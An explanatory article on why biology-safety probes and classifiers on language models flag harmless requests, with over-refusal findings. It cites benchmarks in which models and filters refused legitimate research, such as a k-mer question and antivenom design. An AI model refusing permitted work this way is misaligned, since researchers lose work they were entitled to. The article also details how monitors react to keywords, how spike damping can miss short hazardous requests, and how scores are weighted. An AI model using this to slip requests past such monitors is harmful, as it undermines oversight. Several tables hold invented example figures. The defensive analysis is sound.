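He et al. collected about 64 biology terms, such as the names of toxins and tightly regulated pathogens, from the written rules behind Anthropic's classifiers. They paired each term with 12 harmless contexts, including crossword clues, typo corrections, translations, code comments and questions about word origins. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one prompt for each pair, about 768 in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated how suspicious each prompt was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept only the 448 that it rated 1.

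Every probe did worse on this set than on the standard biology tests. The fine-tuned language-model classifier dropped by a similar amount, so the weakness isn't specific to linear probes. The researchers' own probe, which combines top-K pooling with the variance penalty, ranked second on both models. It beat the sliding-window probe by 1.53 points of AUROC on Llama 3.1 and 2.66 points on Qwen3.

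On the standard biology tests, the same probe's lead in AUROC was only 0.81 and 0.70 points. The larger lead on the keyword set is consistent with the probe relying less on single words, although lower scores also leave more room for improvement. The comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the pooling rule and how much from the penalty.

AUROC also doesn't show how many of the 448 prompts would raise a flag at a deployed threshold, which is what a developer most needs to know. The screening removed any prompt that Haiku rated even slightly suspicious, so the set contains crosswords and spelling questions but few of the borderline research questions that a biologist might ask.

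A developer can get more from a grid of terms and contexts by adding ordinary words as controls. These invented numbers are the highest smoothed scores for nine prompts, with a threshold of zero:

| Term | Crossword clue | Spelling question | Code comment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plague | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| fever | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| harvest | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
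| Average | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Each score splits into four parts:

score = overall average + effect of the term + effect of the context + remainder

Here the term averages span 3.5 points and the context averages only about 0.3, so the probe is reacting to the term. If the context averages had the larger span, the developer would look at the prompt format instead. A large remainder would mean that some terms score high only in particular contexts, and those prompts would be worth reading individually.

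### What the published token maps show

The sliding-window probe flags the novelist's message about "Neo-Ebola". The message contains 75 words and punctuation marks, and the two invented disease names are the 36th and 40th of these. "Sci-fi novel" appears about 30 positions before the names, and "fictional diseases" about 20 before. Attention could therefore have carried this harmless context forward to the names, so the false alarm can't be explained by the context coming too late.

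The hidden states at the disease names may instead have held too little information about the novel, or the probe may not have used it. The map doesn't show which happened. An analyst could find out by training a second probe to recognise fiction from the hidden states at disease names. If the second probe succeeds, the information was available and the biology probe didn't use it. Better training data might fix that.

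The example also shows why smoothing doesn't always remove keyword spikes. Suppose harmless tokens score −2, each disease name is one token scoring +11, and the threshold is zero. With the moving average described earlier, the first name raises the smoothed score only to −0.7. The second name, four tokens later, raises it to about 0.15 and triggers the flag. In practice, a name like "Neo-Ebola" is usually several tokens, so one mention can produce several high scores in a row.

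Another map shows an almost identical request, in which the writer starts from the real disease brucellosis and suggests invented variants such as "brucillex syndrome". He and colleagues attribute the sliding-window probe's mistake to such invented terms. But "brucellosis" appears ten words before "brucillex", so the real name may have produced the high score at the invented one. Replacing "brucellosis" with "bruschetta" but keeping "brucillex" would help show which name caused the score.

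The laboratory-automation text explains how robots can control the volume of a bacterial suspension and the timing of infection so that every disc gets the same treatment. This is probably routine genetic engineering of plants, in which researchers expose discs of leaf to a bacterium that carries new DNA. The text has no single alarming name, but within 66 words and punctuation marks, "bacterial" appears three times, and "infection" and "post-infection" once each. According to He and colleagues, the baseline probes put substantial weight on terms like these and flagged the text, while their own probe did not. A map can show that high scores extend across such a passage, but not whether the probe reacts to the vocabulary or to the laboratory procedure it describes.

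In another example from the same group, a user asks how to grow and store a good batch of cells without losing their tolerance to stress. The text in the map names no pathogen, toxin or disease, so matching forbidden words wouldn't explain the baseline probes' false alarm. The question begins "One last question", so the map leaves out earlier turns, which may contain the source tokens. The map also includes the model's reasoning, which begins by restating the request. A peak there could reflect the model's wording, the user's or both.

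The last two examples are requests for strategy advice in a game like *Plague Inc.*, in which the player spreads a simulated disease. Most of the probes flagged them, and He and colleagues present them as failures. Requiring several high-scoring windows helps little, because a long conversation about winning such a game can contain enough of them to trigger the probe. The text showing that the conversation is harmless may appear only once, when the user names the game.

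### Telling four kinds of false alarm apart

An analyst who finds an apparently harmless exchange among the flags can work through four checks:

1. **Label.** Give the exchange and the written policy to two biologists, without the probe's score or map. If they say the policy covers the exchange, the harmless label is wrong and the probe did what its developers asked.
2. **Template.** Keep the system prompt, formatting and fixed instructions, but replace the conversation with an unrelated one, such as a question about paint. If the score stays above the threshold, the cause is a template artefact.
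3. **Keyword.** Restore the conversation and replace the highest-scoring term with a neutral one of the same grammatical kind. Replace all its repetitions and close variants too, since "Ebola-X" could keep the score high after "Neo-Ebola" has gone. If the score falls below the threshold, and falls much further than when other content words are replaced, the cause is an isolated keyword spike.
4. **Vocabulary.** Replace the remaining technical terms one after another, in several random orders. If the score falls gradually and crosses the threshold only after many replacements, the cause is sustained technical vocabulary.

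Here are invented results for four flagged exchanges. The figures are the highest smoothed scores, and the threshold is zero.

| Exchange | Original | Unrelated conversation, same template | Top term replaced | All technical terms replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist naming a fever | 0.9 | −2.3 | −1.6 | −1.7 |
| Brewery's guide to handling yeast | 1.2 | −2.2 | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| Spelling question sent through a quiz app | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
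| Summary of a vaccine grant | 1.5 | −2.4 | 1.3 | −0.9 |

The probe's score spikes at a keyword in the novelist's message, while the quiz app's template keeps the score high whatever the user asks. The brewery guide and the grant summary produce the same score pattern as each other, but the policy might allow one and restrict the other. Editing the text further can't show whether it does, so the label check comes first.

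**An isolated keyword spike** appears on the map as one or two short peaks in text that otherwise scores low. The usual fix is to add harmless training examples that use the keyword in many contexts. The developer should keep some keywords out of the new training data and test on those, because the probe could learn only that the added keywords are safe. False alarms persisted in work by He and colleagues despite plenty of harmless technical text in training, so a pooling rule that requires several high-scoring windows is also worth trying.

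**Sustained technical vocabulary** raises scores across a broad stretch of text, with no single word standing out. Changing the pooling rule may not fix this, because such a passage can fill all eight windows that a top-K probe averages. He et al. acknowledge that their probe still performs worse on professional conversations dense with specialist terms, particularly long ones. A sensible first repair would be to add more harmless expert conversations to the training data, matching the length of real ones.

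A second classifier can also help if it makes different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that a probe's scores were less correlated with a language-model classifier's scores than two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. But these results come from jailbreak attempts, so they don't show that the probe and classifier disagree about harmless biology. They may often agree, since the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy also dropped on the keyword test set.

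Whether a false alarm leads to a refusal also depends on how the system combines the scores. Cunningham and colleagues give the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second classifier 0.45. If the final threshold were zero and the probe scored 3, the second classifier would have to score below about −3.7 to prevent a refusal. For flags caused by sustained vocabulary, a developer might get better results by giving the second classifier more weight.

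**A template artefact** is hard to recognise from one map. The sign is a peak on or just after the same boilerplate in flagged exchanges on unrelated subjects. Anthropic's developer help page, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*, recommends logging blocked requests to find patterns in the false positives. Grouping the logged requests by application and system prompt would make these artefacts easier to find.

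Fixed text around a request can greatly change how often a model refuses. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 36 biology prompts under four alternative system prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. The study measured refusals by complete systems, not flags from a probe, but its results are a good reason to run the template check. The fix is to use the same templates in the harmful and harmless halves of the training data. If the probe scores the template tokens, leaving them out of the pooling may also help, but information from the template can still reach later tokens through attention.

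**A wrong label** doesn't produce a distinctive pattern on the map. The mistake may be in the analyst's label or in the training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes on scores from a larger classifier instead of the original labels, and found that this worked about as well. A probe trained this way can reproduce the larger classifier's mistakes. If the larger classifier also flags the exchange, the developer should look for similar training examples with high harm scores, correct any wrong scores and retrain the probe, since changing the pooling rule would leave the mistake in the data.

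Sometimes harmless biology is flagged because the labeling policy is deliberately broad. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5's biology classifier a safety margin that covers requests which are very likely benign. Even after the August 2026 retraining, the system continued to redirect requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model. A virologist would reasonably call this a false alarm, but more training on the same policy would only make the classifier apply it more consistently. A narrower policy or separate access for verified users could fix the problem. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers verified users more permissive biology safeguards on some of its models.

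Experts may also disagree about the right label. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Anthropic's biological safety classifier flagged a request to write a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism new or enhanced abilities. Anthropic said that vaccine research can look much like weapons work and that it had erred on the side of caution. A developer should record disagreements between reviewers instead of forcing every disputed case into a harmless or harmful label, and should exclude disputed cases from the false-positive rate.

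### Damping spikes can hide a short, real request

A pooling rule uses only the token scores, so it cannot distinguish an invented disease name from a brief but dangerous request if both produce the same sequence of scores. A rule that ignores brief peaks would remove the false alarm but also miss the request. Separating the two requires either retraining the probe to produce better token scores or using a classifier that draws on other information.

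An experiment by He and colleagues gives some evidence of this drawback. They normally apply their variance penalty only to harmless training examples. When they applied it to harmful ones too, accuracy fell for all three pooling rules on all three models. The table shows the change in log-space AUROC, in percentage points, on their chemical-weapons tests.

| Pooling rule | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
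|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling-window attention | −2.48 | −1.15 | −4.79 |
| Sliding window with weighted loss | −0.21 | −0.62 | −0.15 |
| Top-K windows | −0.73 | −1.53 | −1.19 |

Several of these drops are smaller than the variation between training runs, but all nine go in the same direction. The researchers attribute them to the penalty suppressing valid signals when the harmful evidence is spread over separate places. The experiment doesn't directly measure the risk to short requests, because it doesn't break down the results by the length of the harmful passage.

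A developer can measure that risk with harmful test exchanges in which biologists have marked the decisive passage. The developer groups the exchanges by the length of that passage and compares the share of each group that the probe catches before and after the change, with both versions set to the same false-positive rate on harmless biology. An average over all exchanges could hide a serious drop in detection for the shortest passages, especially if the test set contains few of them.

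In a two-stage system, it may be better to leave the probe sensitive and let the second classifier correct its false alarms. A keyword spike then only adds some computing time, and a short but hazardous request still reaches the second classifier. That classifier has to be good at recognising harmless uses of alarming words, so the developer should run the keyword test set on it as well as on the probe.

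### Evidence from researchers' blocked requests

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign science more often than their language-model classifiers did, though they don't say by how much. The probe and the classifiers had the same refusal rate on ordinary chatbot conversations, so equal false-positive rates on everyday chat don't guarantee equal rates on science. A developer should therefore also check the threshold on harmless biology.

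Their deployment figures loosely fit this finding. The refusal rate on production traffic was 0.050% for the system with a probe and 0.036% for an earlier two-stage system without one. These rates come from separate deployments, so the probe may not be the reason for the difference.

Later studies of biology requests test complete products, and providers rarely disclose whether their filters include a probe. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of 61 legitimate research tasks with refusals of 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The 16 combinations of model and agent software refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters rather than the models. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked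 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

One of the legitimate tasks was to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. Wintermute and colleagues suggest that the word "toxin" could trigger a filter on this task. They found that systems that refused more legitimate tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, and they take this as a sign that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal.

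The correlation is weak evidence that the systems rely on keywords. Lowering any classifier's threshold raises its refusals of both kinds of task, so systems that differed only in strictness would show a strong correlation even if none of them relied on keywords. The higher refusal rate on legitimate tasks is better evidence, because those tasks contained many alarming terms, while the writers of the hazardous tasks had avoided obvious ones. Replacing "toxin" with a neutral term in otherwise identical tasks would test the explanation directly.

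Weidener and colleagues come closer to such a test. Their benchmark has 47 sets of three protein-design prompts, in which the task stays the same and the target changes. In one set, the targets are a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. On these prompts, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95% across 19 models. The wording isn't perfectly matched, since the human and toxin versions in the published example also name different software. Such differences may average out over 47 sets, but an analyst explaining one flag should change only the words that name the target.

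A model can refuse a harmless biology question yet answer one that seems more sensitive. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus refused to answer "what is a *k*-mer?", a basic question about short stretches of a DNA sequence, but freely discussed the genomics of pathogenic viruses the same week. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about removing human DNA from clinical samples, although the older Opus 5 and several open models answered it. These are one researcher's experiences, and the filters may have changed during the week of the *k*-mer refusal. An analyst investigating such a case would need a log of the model and filter versions as well as the text.

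Stricter safeguards don't have to block more harmless work. *BioTIER* (2026), a comparison of 52 models, concludes that refusing more high-risk requests need not mean refusing more ordinary biology. Weidener and colleagues measure the balance with Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', with no improvement in refusing dual-use prompts. J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though these prompts describe plausible research. A developer with a more permissive policy would therefore need different labels. With suitable labels, J can also be used to compare a probe before and after a repair.
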